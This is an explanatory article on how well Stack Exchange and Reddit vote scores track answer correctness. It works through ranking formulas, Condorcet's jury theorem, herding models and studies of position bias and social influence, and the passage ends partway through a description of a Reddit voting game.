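# How accurate community-voted answers are as a proxy for correctness

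## What votes record and how their accuracy is measured

Question-and-answer sites and discussion forums let readers vote on answers, and they use the votes to decide which answer a visitor sees first. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes the programming site Stack Overflow, works this way, as does Reddit, a forum split into topic boards called subreddits. An answer's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one on Reddit because a new comment starts with its author's own upvote. Many visitors take a high score as a sign that an answer is right. AI developers rely on the same signal when they train models on voted answers or compare a model's output with the top-voted human reply.

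People disagree about whether the score deserves that trust. Some think voters find the right answer. Others think the score mostly reflects the answer's position on the page, when it was posted and how earlier readers voted, or that voters reward helpfulness and style. Judging between these views requires knowing how a site produces a score and how studies define accuracy.

### How an answer gets its score

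Stack Overflow restricts who may vote. Members earn reputation points mostly when other people upvote their posts, and they need 15 points to upvote and 125 to downvote, although Stack Overflow (2025) has since given "free votes" to newcomers with too few points. According to Stack Overflow's blog post *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009), each member had at most 30 votes a day at that time and lost reputation for casting a downvote. Reddit lets any registered user vote once on each comment and doesn't penalize downvoting, so a score of 12 there and a score of 12 on Stack Overflow come from different electorates. Neither site checks that voters know the subject. Reputation is the closest thing to such a check, but a member who earned it by answering questions about web design may also vote on cryptography.

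Stack Overflow intends votes to reflect usefulness as well as correctness. Its *Vote Early, Vote Often* (2010) describes voting as a way to move good content to the top and "wrong or incorrect content" to the bottom, and to build the reputation of people who keep posting useful things. Its help text on voting repeats these purposes and describes an upvote as a sign that a post is "interesting, well-researched, and useful" and as a way to thank the author. The help text lists wrong information as a reason to downvote but doesn't list correctness as a reason to upvote. The up arrow on an answer is labelled as meaning that the answer "is useful".

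According to *What Is Reddiquette*, Make Tech Easier's guide to Reddit etiquette, users should downvote posts that are irrelevant to the subreddit or don't contribute to the topic, not posts they disagree with. MakeUseOf gives the same advice about downvotes but recommends upvoting to show agreement. Under these norms, a relevant, well-argued comment should keep its score even if it is mistaken. The Pew Research Center defined both kinds of vote as ways for users to "indicate their opinion" of what they have read, which is probably closest to how people actually vote.

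The score then sets the order of answers on the page, which on Stack Overflow runs from highest to lowest. *What Is Reddit?*, a journal article, describes the same default for Reddit comments, though readers can choose other orders, such as newest first. Ranking by raw score is known to favor early comments, because readers see them first and they have had the longest time to gather upvotes. A good late comment can therefore sit near the bottom, where few people scroll. In 2009 Reddit introduced a different order, "best", to deal with this, and the forum post *New “Best” comment sorting system* gives that order as the default for new users.

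"Best" treats the votes so far as a sample. It ranks each comment by a cautious estimate of the share of upvotes the comment would get from a much larger number of voters. The estimate is the lower end of a confidence bound that Edwin Wilson worked out in 1927. With p for the observed share of upvotes, n for the number of votes and z = 1.645 for 95% confidence, the bound is

(p + z²/2n − z√[(p(1 − p) + z²/4n)/n]) / (1 + z²/n)

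A comment with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes has a net score of 20 and a lower bound of 0.56. A comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote has a net score of only 9 but ranks higher because its bound is 0.68. A comment with a single upvote has 100% approval but a bound of 0.27, so it stays low until more people vote. Stack Overflow considered the method but doubted that it would help much on its own site, because few questions there draw more than 30 answers, votes are scarcer, and readers might be puzzled to see a low number above a high one. The formula corrects only for small samples, not for who votes or why. The ranking also partly causes the scores, since an answer's position on the page affects how many votes it gets.

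Separately from voting, the person who asked a question on Stack Exchange may mark one answer as accepted. According to Stack Overflow's *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?*, the mark means that the answer worked for the asker personally. Some askers never come back to accept an answer, and others leave the mark where it is after a better answer arrives. Still, the asker usually had the problem and could try the solution, which many of the voters could not.

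For years the sites listed the asker's accepted answer first, whatever its score. Stack Overflow ended this in September 2021 and now sorts by score alone. Other Stack Exchange sites kept the accepted answer on top unless their members asked for a change. Members of the mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology sites did, while those of Super User, Code Review and Puzzling chose to keep the old order. A researcher who takes the first answer on the page as the community's choice may therefore be sampling the asker's choice instead, depending on the site and the year.

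Askers and voters mostly agree. Sun, Vishnu and colleagues (2018), in *ColdRoute*, examined questions with at least five answers on eight Stack Exchange sites. The accepted answer had the highest score about 70% of the time and was among the top three about 95% of the time. A random pick from five answers would match the asker's choice 20% of the time. But askers and voters could influence each other, which makes their agreement weaker as independent confirmation. The sites still listed accepted answers first in 2018, so later voters saw the asker's choice before the other answers, and an asker who came back after a few days could see the scores before choosing.

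### Correct, helpful or liked

People may upvote an answer because they think it is correct, because it helped them, or because they liked it. These often go together, but an answer can easily have one quality without the others. A fix that makes an error message disappear helps the programmer who pastes it in, even if it only hides the fault or opens a security hole. A terse reply can be correct but useless to the beginner who asked. A funny reply can appeal to many readers who never had the problem.

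Stack Exchange members have argued for years about whether to upvote an answer they have not tried. The strict position is that members should vote, up or down, only when they can confidently judge the contents. They need not be experts, but they must understand what the answer proposes and how it applies to the problem. Many members vote more freely. Someone who lacks the time or training to check each step of a long solution to a hard mathematics problem may upvote it because similarly detailed solutions have usually been right when they did check. Someone who reads that silicone caulk degrades in a bathroom may upvote the tip because it seems sensible and worth remembering, without planning to test it. Each of these votes adds one point to the score, though only the strict voter has checked the answer.

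In *Reasons for voting on questions and answers*, Skeet (2009), a prominent Stack Overflow contributor, described how he votes. He upvotes answers he thinks are "correct and helpful" and downvotes those that are technically wrong or recommend a really bad idea. He doesn't vote on an answer that is merely less helpful than another. Commenters on his post raised other considerations. One looked for answers that taught something new, even if they did not directly address the question. Another usually didn't upvote an answer that was already far ahead of the others. A third complained that people upvote wrong answers to specialist questions because the answers "look right", and that these answers then attract more votes.

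Some votes don't reflect the voter's opinion of the answer. Commenters described users who downvote competing answers to lift their own above them, and Skeet noted the "sympathy" upvotes people give to raise answers with negative scores.

Some questions also have no correct answer. Stack Overflow had long described itself as the place for a single right answer, but on 19 February 2026 it opened opinion-based questions to all its users as an experiment (Stack Overflow, 2026). Votes on which web framework a beginner should learn can record little more than preference or experience. Anyone who tests the accuracy of votes on recent data has to exclude such questions first.

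### Top answers and sorted pairs

To test whether votes track correctness, a researcher needs a judgment of correctness that does not come from the votes. Researchers can often check code by running it and a forecast by comparing it with what happened. For most other questions, the standard is expert-judged accuracy, which is how correct qualified raters find an answer when they assess it for a study. The raters should not see the vote score, because it could influence their ratings. They should also rate correctness separately from clarity and tone, because otherwise their ratings would mix the same judgments that votes do.

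Studies report one of two easily confused measures. Top-answer accuracy is how often the highest-voted answer is correct, or how correct it is. Sorting accuracy is how often votes rank the more correct of two answers to the same question higher, and random ordering would score 50%.

The share of top-voted answers that are correct means little without a comparison to what random, perfect and worst-case voting would produce. Suppose each question has three answers, each independently correct with probability 60%. If people voted at random, the top answer would be correct 60% of the time, so a measured 60% would be no evidence that voters can recognize correct answers. Perfect voters would put a correct answer on top whenever one existed, which happens 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% of the time. Voters who always preferred a wrong answer would still put a correct one on top when all three were correct, which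 happens 0.6³ = 21.6% of the time. A measured 80% would be well above the 60% expected from random voting, which is evidence of skill.

If each of the three answers in a harder subject has a 20% chance of being correct, a top-answer accuracy of 40% is low, but it is double what random voting would give. Even perfect voters could reach only 48.8%, because most questions would have no correct answer.

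With two answers the link between the quantities is simple. If each is correct with probability 60%, independently, then both are correct 36% of the time, neither is 16% of the time, and exactly one is 48% of the time. How people vote matters only when exactly one is correct. With a sorting accuracy of s, top-answer accuracy is therefore

0.36 + 0.48s

Random voting (s = 50%) gives a top-answer accuracy of 60%. Voters who sort correctly 80% of the time raise it to 74.4%, and voters who always sort correctly raise it to 84%. Top-answer accuracy can be modest even when voters sort well. If almost all answers on a site are correct, it can also be high without any contribution from the voters.

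Sorting accuracy avoids the base rate problem but has other weaknesses. It can be high even when every answer to a question is wrong, as long as the less wrong answers have higher scores. It also depends on which pairs the researcher picks, since votes are presumably more likely to be right about a pair scored 300 and −4 than a pair scored 12 and 11. Both answers in a pair have to come from the same question, because a popular question draws more voters to all its answers, good and bad. Top-answer accuracy matters more for someone who reads only the first answer, while sorting accuracy matters more for training an AI model on preference pairs, which are two answers to one question with a label for the preferred one.

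### When the experts disagree

Experts, including dermatologists, also make mistakes and disagree with each other. Researchers usually report agreement between raters as kappa or alpha, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The percentage of answers on which raters agree can be misleading because it includes agreement by chance. For example, if two raters each mark 90% of answers as correct without reading them, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of answers. If two raters who read the answers also mark 90% as correct and agree on 88%, their kappa is only (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.33.

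Disagreement of this kind limits the match between votes and experts that any study can observe, however good the voters are. Say an expert picks the truly better of two answers 80% of the time, voters pick it with probability q, and their errors are independent. Expert and voters match when both are right or both are wrong:

match = 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

If an expert judges 80% of answer pairs correctly, even perfect voters would match the expert on only 80% of pairs. Voters who match the expert on 68% of pairs are also right 80% of the time, assuming their errors are independent of the expert's. Researchers can't observe an expert's accuracy directly, but they can estimate it from how often two experts agree. If two equally accurate experts make independent errors and agree on a share A of pairs, each is right with probability (1 + √(2A − 1))/2. For A = 68%, that is 80%.

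Using more raters raises the ceiling. If three such experts make independent errors, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. The same voters would match that majority on about 74% of pairs instead of 68%. Two studies with different numbers of raters can therefore report different match rates for equally good votes. When a study correlates scores with expert ratings, the usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability, the share of their variation that is not noise. An observed correlation of 0.30 with a reliability of 0.50 becomes 0.42.

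The formula assumes that experts and voters err independently, which is doubtful because a long, confident, neatly formatted answer may mislead both. Suppose experts and voters are each right on 80% of pairs but share half their mistakes. They are then both right on 70% of pairs and both wrong on 10%, so they match on 80%. Putting that figure into the formula gives q = 100%, although the voters are right on only 80% of pairs. If experts and voters shared all their mistakes, they would match on every pair, and even the uncorrected figure would overstate how often the voters were right.

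## The view that votes find the right answer

Stack Overflow's creators, Joel Spolsky and Jeff Atwood, expected voting to correct mistakes over time. Three months after the launch, Spolsky answered early critics in *Stack Overflow is a Wiki* (2008), a post on his blog, Joel on Software. He compared them to journalists who mocked a Wikipedia error that someone fixed before the column appeared in print. Voting on Stack Overflow never closes, and members can edit each other's answers. Search engines already supplied 81% of the site's traffic, so most readers would reach a page well after the first votes, when the answers had improved. Spolsky advised anyone who saw a good answer ranked below a worse one to stop complaining and vote the worse one down and the better one up.

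Two years later Stack Overflow compared its sites to a representative democracy and quoted the American revolutionary Samuel Adams, who wanted a voter to remember that he is not "making a present or a compliment to please an individual". In the same post it announced a badge for members who cast all 30 of their daily votes, which rewards voting often more than voting carefully. The company evidently thought more votes would produce better rankings.

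Some defenders of voting make a weaker claim. *Why reddit style voting is actually great*, a post on the forum The Motte, defends votes as an accurate record of what readers like and dislike, whether or not the comment is true. The stronger claim is that a crowd of ordinary readers, many of them unsure of the answer, can pick out the correct one more reliably than most of its members could alone. The best-known argument for this dates from 1785.

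### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a group that chooses between two options by majority vote, where one option is correct. His theorem has two conditions:

- **Competence.** Every voter has the same chance of choosing correctly, and it is above 50%.
- **Independence.** Whether one voter is right has no bearing on how likely another is to be right.

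If both hold, a larger group is right more often than a smaller one, and the accuracy of a very large group approaches 100%.

Take 11 voters who are each right with probability p. A correct majority needs at least six correct votes, and the chance of exactly k correct votes is

C(11, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of 11. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the chance of exactly six correct votes is 22.1%, of seven 23.6%, of eight 17.7%, and of nine or more 11.9%. The majority is therefore right about 75% of the time. With 101 such voters it is right about 98% of the time.

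By the same arithmetic, when voters do worse than chance, the majority is right less often than one voter picked at random. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 11 voters is right about 25% of the time, and the majority of 101 voters about 2%.

Questions on Stack Exchange often have more than two answers, which makes the competence condition easier to meet. In 2001, Christian List and Robert Goodin extended the theorem to many options. Dietrich and Spiekermann explain in *Jury Theorems* that a voter then needs only to be more likely to pick the correct option than any particular wrong one. Suppose a question has four answers, and each voter picks the correct one 31% of the time and each wrong one 23% of the time. Most voters pick a wrong answer, but with 1,000 independent voters the correct answer comes first more than 99% of the time. Voters on a website can also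 upvote several answers or none, so the equivalent condition there is that the correct answer gains more net votes per voter, on average, than any wrong one.

The requirement that all voters be equally competent matters because adding less competent voters can make the majority less accurate. Three experts who are each right 90% of the time have a correct majority 97% of the time. If eight people who guess at random join them, the majority of all 11 is right only about 79% of the time, because the guessers can outvote the experts. When a site counts every vote equally, attracting more voters to a question therefore doesn't always make the result more accurate.

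Defenders can reply that knowledgeable members influence the page before most people vote. *Discovering Value from Community Activity on Focused Question Answering Sites* (Anderson and colleagues, 2012) found that Stack Overflow members with high reputation tend to answer first. If experts write the early answers, then the early votes, which count for a lot, go mostly to answers by people who know the subject. But reputation comes mainly from votes, so the finding isn't independent evidence that the early answers are correct. *Mining Stack Exchange*, by Posnett, Warburg and colleagues, has the same problem because it treats consistently above-average answer scores as a sign of expertise. Studies like these can't be used to test the accuracy of votes because they assume it.

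### Copying and shared mistakes

Voters on a website can usually see how others have voted, which threatens the independence condition. One model of this adds an opinion leader. Each voter copies the leader with some probability c and otherwise judges alone, with the usual chance p of being right. When the leader is wrong, a voter gets the answer right only by not copying and then judging correctly, which has probability (1 − c) × p. A large crowd can overrule a mistaken leader only if this is above one half, so the theorem's conclusion for very large groups survives only if

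c < 1 − 1/(2p)

For voters who are right 60% of the time on their own, the limit on copying is one sixth. If they copy the leader a quarter of the time, each voter is right only 45% of the time on questions the leader gets wrong, so a very large crowd almost always sides with the leader. The majority of thousands of votes is then right 60% of the time, the same as the leader alone. More accurate voters can copy more often, and for those who are right 90% of the time the limit is 44%. On a voting site, the score beside an answer can influence voters as the leader does here, and researchers have measured this kind of herding.

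Hiding the score would not be enough to make voters independent, because people who never communicate can still make the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls the shared influences behind such mistakes common causes. If jurors all hear the same witness and the witness lies convincingly, most of them will be wrong. Voters on a programming question may all have learned from the same outdated tutorial.

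This makes the two conditions hard to meet together. Across all questions, voters are plausibly right more often than not, but their mistakes cluster on the same confusing questions, so their judgments are not independent. Within a single question, with its evidence held fixed, their judgments may well be independent, but on a confusing question voters are more often wrong than right. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a version of the theorem that allows for this, requiring only that easy questions outnumber equally misleading ones. Larger groups still do better, but instead of approaching 100%, their accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the evidence points the right way, plus half the share on which it points neither way.

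For example, suppose 80% of questions are easy, and each voter has a 70% chance of getting them right. The other 20% are misleading, and each voter has only a 30% chance. The average voter is then right 62% of the time, and applying Condorcet's original theorem to that average would suggest that a large crowd is almost always right. But a large crowd gets nearly all the easy questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so adding more voters cannot raise its accuracy above 80%.

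One reply on behalf of voters is that people who are wrong more often than right should eventually notice and reverse their judgments, as Dietrich and Spiekermann point out, so systematic incompetence shouldn't last. But this requires voters to find out how the answer turned out, and a person who upvotes a tip about bathroom caulk and never tries it doesn't.

The theorem fits best when each voter has private evidence, as when several doctors each run a separate test on the same patient. Programmers who try an answer in their own projects come close to this, because each has a different machine and a different bug, and the result doesn't depend on what the previous voter thought. If most upvotes on a Stack Overflow answer came from people who had tried it, 50 upvotes would amount to 50 rough experiments. But the score doesn't distinguish those voters from the ones who only read the answer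 and liked it.

### Pooled diagnoses by doctors

The conditions nearly hold on the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where physicians and medical students solve teaching cases that other members have written up from their own practice. Each solver works alone, without seeing a running tally of answers, and learns the answer only after submitting a ranked list of diagnoses.

In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) compared single solvers with groups of two to nine on 1,572 of these cases. They pooled a group's lists by giving each solver's top diagnosis one point, the next half a point, the one after that a third of a point, and so on, then ranking the diagnoses by their totals. A list counted as correct if its top three entries included the right diagnosis. Single solvers were correct on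 62.5% of cases and groups of nine on 85.6%. Even groups of two were 12.5 percentage points more accurate than single solvers.

Group size mattered more than experience. Specialists working alone on cases in their own field were right 66.3% of the time, while pairs of solvers from outside that field were right 77.7% of the time. Groups of nine with no fully qualified attending physician reached 82.1%.

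Part of this gain could come from the scoring. Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues (2023), in *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*, pointed out that the earlier team had merged different wordings of the correct diagnosis but not of wrong ones, so three solvers who agreed on a wrong disease but worded it differently could split their points, while three who agreed on the right one pooled theirs. Kurvers and colleagues reanalyzed 1,333 of the cases with software that matched every diagnosis, right or wrong, to a standard medical vocabulary. Groups still did better under this fairer scoring. Single solvers were now correct 46% of the time, at least partly because the software accepted only exact matches, and groups of ten were correct 76% of the time.

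Those figures also illustrate the theorem for many options. In a choice between two options, adding voters who are right 46% of the time would make the group less accurate. Here it made the group much more accurate, most likely because the wrong answers were split among many different diseases.

It is less clear how much this supports votes on websites. Human Diagnosis Project solvers have medical training, though a fifth of them were still students, and the platform drops cases that users flag as unclear. More importantly, solvers produce a diagnosis before they see anyone else's. A website voter reads an answer, with its reasoning and confident tone, before deciding whether to approve of it. Agreement among people who reached a conclusion separately is better evidence than approval from people who read the same text. Pooled forecasts are closer to the diagnosis case, since forecasters also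 commit to their own answer.

### Voting with the score in view

If votes had to be independent to rank content well, visible scores should make rankings worse. Celis, Krafft and Kobe tested this in *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems* (2016), measuring quality by how much readers learned. Earlier experiments had defined the best content as whatever people chose when they couldn't see each other's votes. Celis, Krafft and Kobe objected that this definition assumes the crowd's private preferences are right.

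The researchers hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and ran two short courses, one on programming and one on art styles. In each course, ten people answered questions on five lessons and explained their answers. Four separate groups of 25 then upvoted the explanations they thought were good. Three of the groups saw earlier votes and a list sorted by score, as on Stack Overflow, while the fourth saw no votes and a list in random order. New participants then read two explanations per lesson, without the lesson, and took a test. Some read a voting group's top two, some read two picked at random, and some read the two that the researchers had graded highest.

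In a survey at the end, participants also rated their own skill before and after the course on a scale from 0 to 4. Those who read explanations chosen with visible votes reported the most learning, significantly more than those who read explanations chosen by independent votes, by experts or at random. With a stricter threshold to account for the many comparisons, only the advantage over independent votes remained significant.

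The test scores gave weaker support. They were highest on average with visible votes, but most of the differences across both courses were not significant. The advantage over the experts' choices was significant in the art course and in a model that combined both courses, but not in programming alone. Celis and colleagues think the test was too small to detect a real difference. They may be right, but people may also have overestimated how much they had learned. Their rating of their skill after the course correlated at only about 0.31 with their test score.

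Three professors who had not taken part graded every explanation for its usefulness to students. They gave the experts' choices significantly higher grades than the choices made with visible votes, but their grades barely differed between visible and independent voting. Readers still seemed to learn at least as much from the crowd's choices as from the experts'.

The experiment had only one group of independent voters per course, so a few odd choices by 25 people could have lowered that group's results. Visible voting both showed the scores and put popular explanations first, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also measured learning, which an explanation can promote without being fully correct. Still, the results are a fair challenge to the view that dependence between voters must ruin a ranking. Celis and colleagues suggest that visible scores may direct attention to good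 explanations that voters would otherwise overlook, or that some voters deliberately push back when they see an overrated one.

### True and false links on Reddit

*Engagement with fact-checked posts on Reddit* (Bond and Garrett, 2023) covers about 29,000 Reddit discussions of political news from 2016 to 2018, with 9.8 million comments. Bond and Garrett searched the comments for links to fact-checks by PolitiFact, Snopes or the Washington Post and applied those verdicts to the posts. Posts rated true had a mean score of 3,510, against 1,770 for posts rated false. Posts rated true also drew more comments, 930 on average against 582, and their discussions lasted longer. By contrast, earlier research on Twitter had found that false stories spread further and faster than true ones.

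This gives some support to the view that votes follow the truth, but the evidence is indirect because Bond and Garrett studied posts linking to news stories, not answers to questions. A true story about an election doesn't compete on the same page with a false one about a celebrity, so the difference in scores doesn't measure how accurately votes sort answers. Two large political subreddits, r/politics and r/The_Donald, supplied about a quarter of the posts, and a few very popular posts can raise an average a great deal. The study also left out stories that nobody had checked because they were so obviously true or false.

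The gap in discussion between true and false posts depended on whether someone had posted a fact-check in the thread. Where nobody had, true posts drew 61 comments on average and false ones 87, a difference that was not statistically significant. Readers may lose interest in a false story once a comment exposes it, and comments on false posts did fall off faster after the fact-check appeared. But popular posts may also attract more fact-checkers, and Reddit doesn't show when each vote was cast, so Bond and Garrett could not establish whether the popularity or the fact-check came first.

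If the fact-checks did cause the difference, they would support a more modest version of the view. Most readers may be unable to spot a false claim on their own but able to recognize a good correction. In the theorem's terms, the correction makes each voter more competent but less independent, and the gain in competence can outweigh the loss of independence. Comments under a Stack Overflow answer could work the same way, as long as someone who sees the error comments and later voters read the comment.

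### Where votes should fail

Studies can test this view by comparing votes with an outside standard of correctness. If the view is right, votes should sort answers well when readers can test the answers themselves, because their judgments are then competent and largely independent. The clearest case is a command that either runs or fails. Votes should sort answers poorly when readers can't see the errors, such as a security hole in working code or a drug interaction unknown to laypeople.

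More votes should improve accuracy on questions the voters understand, but make no difference or even reduce it on the rest. In the earlier example with easy and misleading questions, 11 independent voters put the right answer first on 92% of the easy questions and only 8% of the misleading ones, and a larger crowd would widen the gap. A wrong answer that looks right to most readers is likely to win by a wide margin, so a large lead is not always a sign that the answer is correct.

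Votes should also become less informative as voters rely more on the existing score. An answer with 40 upvotes from people who tried it deserves more trust than one with 40 upvotes from people who saw that it was already ahead. If experts found that votes separated correct answers from incorrect ones no better than chance, even where readers could easily test the answers, that would be strong evidence against the view.

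## The view that votes follow position, timing and earlier votes

Many researchers who study voting data doubt that a high score is good evidence of a good answer, because two equally good answers can end up with very different scores, sometimes only because one author posted first.

### How equal answers get unequal scores

Suppose two Stack Overflow members post equally good answers to a question, one at 9:00 and the other at 9:40. For 40 minutes, readers can upvote only the first. If even one reader does, that answer ranks above the second as soon as the second is posted. Readers start at the top of the page, and many leave once they have a solution, so the top answer gets more readers and therefore more votes, which keep it on top.

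Suppose 1,000 people visit a page with two answers, the earlier one on top. All of them read the top answer, 40% also read the second, and 5% of each answer's readers upvote it. The top answer gets 50 votes and the second gets 20, although readers liked both equally and voted honestly. Reddit's "best" order would narrow the gap, but the earlier answer would still rank first. With no downvotes, its lower confidence bound would be 0.95, against 0.88 for the second.

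An answer can get extra votes because of its place on the page (position bias) or because voters see earlier votes (social influence bias). These effects are hard to tell apart when the site also sorts by score, as in the experiment with short courses.

Timing can matter even more when a post competes with thousands of others. Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, cite a finding by Eric Gilbert that Reddit users overlooked 52% of the site's most popular links the first time someone submitted them. The links were the same each time, so their content can't explain why users ignored them at first and upvoted them later.

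### Voting in proportion to earlier votes

The simplest model of this process is the Pólya urn, which several researchers have adapted to online voting. In the model, two equally good answers start with one vote each, and each new voter picks an answer with probability equal to its share of the votes so far.

The first voter is equally likely to pick A or B. If A gets that vote, it leads 2 to 1, and the second voter picks A with probability 2/3. The chance that A gets both votes is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that B gets both is the same, so the chance that each gets one vote is also 1/3. If the two votes were independent coin tosses, the chance of an even split would be 1/2.

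The pattern holds for any number of voters. The chance of one particular sequence in which A gets k of n votes is k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives

1/(n + 1)

whatever k is, so every split is equally likely. With many voters, A's final share can be anything from 0 to 100% with equal probability. Half the time one answer ends with at least three quarters of the votes, and one time in five the split is 9 to 1 or more lopsided. If 100 people tossed coins instead, one answer would get 75 or more votes less than once in a million pages.

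The split also settles early. Once A leads 75 to 25, its final share will fall between about 66% and 83% in 95% of cases. In this model, a steady three-to-one lead mostly reflects what the first dozen voters happened to do, though a reader might take it for the considered opinion of hundreds of people. A head start also has a lasting effect. If A collects two votes before B appears, so that A starts with three votes to B's one, A finishes ahead seven times in eight.

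Real voters also look at the answers, so suppose they find A one and a half times as convincing as B. They pick A 60% of the time when the votes are level, and otherwise weight each answer's appeal by its votes. If voting continued forever, A would end up with nearly all the votes. Few questions get close to 97 votes, and even after that many, B still leads about 14% of the time, compared with about 2% if the same 97 people had judged independently.

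### Page order on Stack Exchange

Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016), in *The Myopia of Crowds*, looked for these effects in 250 Stack Exchange communities, using five million posts and 23 million votes from 2009 to September 2014. They studied only questions with at least two answers, because voters had nothing to rank on the about 10% of questions with no answer and the 42% with only one.

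For each vote, they recorded the state of every answer on the page just before the vote was cast, including the answer's score, position, age, length, readability and author's reputation. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each attribute changes the odds that a voter picks an answer, holding the other attributes fixed. They scaled all the attributes from 0 to 1 to make the effects comparable, and ran a separate regression for each number of answers on a page, from 2 to 20.

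An answer's position on the page and its share of the page's words affected votes most. The author's reputation, the number of links and the readability of the text had little effect. Voters preferred answers that were long compared with the others, but an answer's total number of words had a slightly negative effect, which suggests that an answer gains votes by taking up more of the screen. The effects of position and share of words were both larger on pages with more answers, and the regressions also predicted votes better on those pages. Burghardt and colleagues suspect that people faced with ten answers stop comparing them and rely on shortcuts.

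Voters favored the accepted answer even before the asker accepted it, which may reflect its quality. They favored it more strongly afterwards, and the increase was larger on questions with more answers. Accepting an answer doesn't make it more correct, so the extra votes probably came from the acceptance mark. Askers relied on an answer's position and length even more than voters did. Askers need no reputation to accept an answer, and the researchers think they may be less able than voters to recognize the right one.

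The effect of posting order shrank on longer pages, whereas voters' preference for newer answers should have grown there if those answers were winning votes by improving on earlier ones. Another possible explanation is that people who vote late are less careful than those who vote early. The most serious problem is that good answers rise to the top, so part of the apparent effect of position may be an effect of quality. Burghardt and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate the two.

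Stack Overflow listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest until August 2009, then switched to random order, which allowed a cleaner test. In *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019) compared about 200,000 votes on such ties from before the change with about 2.8 million from after it. They left out questions that already had an accepted answer.

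The older of two tied answers was up to 30% more likely to get the vote when it always came first than when the order was random. On pages with about 15 answers, it got the vote about 45% of the time when it came first and 35% of the time under random order. Random order puts it first half the time, so it must have got the vote only about 25% of the time when it came second, which means that moving up one place almost doubled its chances. An earlier study of the same change to how ties were ordered found no significant effect, but it pooled pages with different numbers of answers, and the effect depends on that number.

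In the same work, the researchers paid 498 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to "choose the most correct answer" to ten questions from Stack Exchange's site for people learning English. Each question showed either two or eight answers in random order. Some workers saw no scores, while others saw invented scores, with the answers sorted by score. With eight answers, both groups preferred those near the top, and workers who saw scores chose from the top half 68% of the time. With two answers and no scores, workers slightly preferred the second, which the researchers couldn't explain.

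With two answers, the invented scores produced almost the same preference for the top answer as real votes on Stack Exchange's non-technical sites. Burghardt and colleagues concluded that position matters more than quality on most pages. The match doesn't prove this, because real voters knew that other members had put that answer at the top, which gave them a better reason to choose it. The experiment also gave some support to the opposite view, because the workers largely agreed on which answers were good. When the researchers averaged over position, the popularity of answers in one group correlated at 0.67 to 0.80 with their popularity in the other.

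### Separating early votes from quality

Good answers tend to get both early and late votes, so an ordinary regression of late votes on early votes counts some of the effect of quality as an effect of early votes. Dev and colleagues addressed this with an instrumental variable, which changes the suspected cause (here, early votes) and can affect the outcome (late votes) only through that cause.

Economists use the method to estimate how much education raises earnings. Able people may both study longer and earn more, so simply comparing the earnings of people with more and less education misleads. People who grew up near a college are more likely to attend one, and if growing up there doesn't raise earnings in any other way, their extra earnings must come from their extra education.

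As instruments for early votes, Dev and colleagues used how soon an answer followed the question and whether it came first, second or later. For example, answers posted an hour earlier might gain two more early votes and one more later vote on average. If the head start affects later votes only through early votes, each early vote must have brought half a later vote. They needed two instruments because they estimated the effects of early votes and early position together.

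The analysis covered about 1.9 million answers from three Stack Exchange sites, on English, mathematics and general computing (Super User). The estimates below treat the first 5% of votes on a question's answers as early.

| Site | Effect of early votes, ordinary regression | Effect of early votes, with instruments | Effect of early position, ordinary regression | Effect of early position, with instruments |
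|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Super User | 1.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.21 |

The effect of early votes fell by about half on every site, so much of what looks like herding in ordinary voting data probably reflects answer quality. The remaining effect is still substantial. The effect of position nearly doubled on the English site and hardly changed on the mathematics site.

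The method assumes that posting early brings later votes only through early votes and position. No data can test this assumption, and it is doubtful, because someone who answers late can correct mistakes in earlier answers, or may post only when the others have missed something. People with high reputation also tend to answer early. Dev and colleagues adjusted for the author's reputation, but they admit that it is an imperfect measure of expertise.

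### The effect of one early upvote

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor avoided that assumption with a five-month randomized experiment on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. They assigned 101,281 comments to get an early upvote, an early downvote or no added vote. Because the assignment was random, any later difference between the groups had to come from the added vote.

According to MIT News, the next person to see a comment with the extra upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it. These comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average and were 30% more likely to reach a very high score.

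The extra downvotes had no lasting effect overall. They attracted more downvotes, but also upvotes from readers who thought the comment deserved better, and the two roughly canceled out. The urn model doesn't include this correction, so it overstates the lasting effect of early downvotes, though it may describe the effect of early upvotes better.

In the blog post *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor (2013) considered whether the upvote merely drew more attention to a comment or attracted people who like to upvote. The treated comments did attract more voters, but the share of upvotes also rose within groups of similar users, so at least some people seem to have changed their opinion of the comment.

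The upvotes had this effect on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on stories about economics, IT, general news or "fun". Programming questions are closest to IT, so the result may not carry over to Stack Overflow. Other people's votes may influence readers less when they can check a claim, though that wouldn't explain why the effect was missing for "fun".

### Reddit scores and independent choices

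*GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018) used an online game to test how much information votes carry despite these biases. Players saw two images posted to the same subreddit, without their scores. They said which they preferred and guessed which had the higher score on Reddit. About 2,660 people made 20,674 choices across 400 pairs, around 50 per pair.

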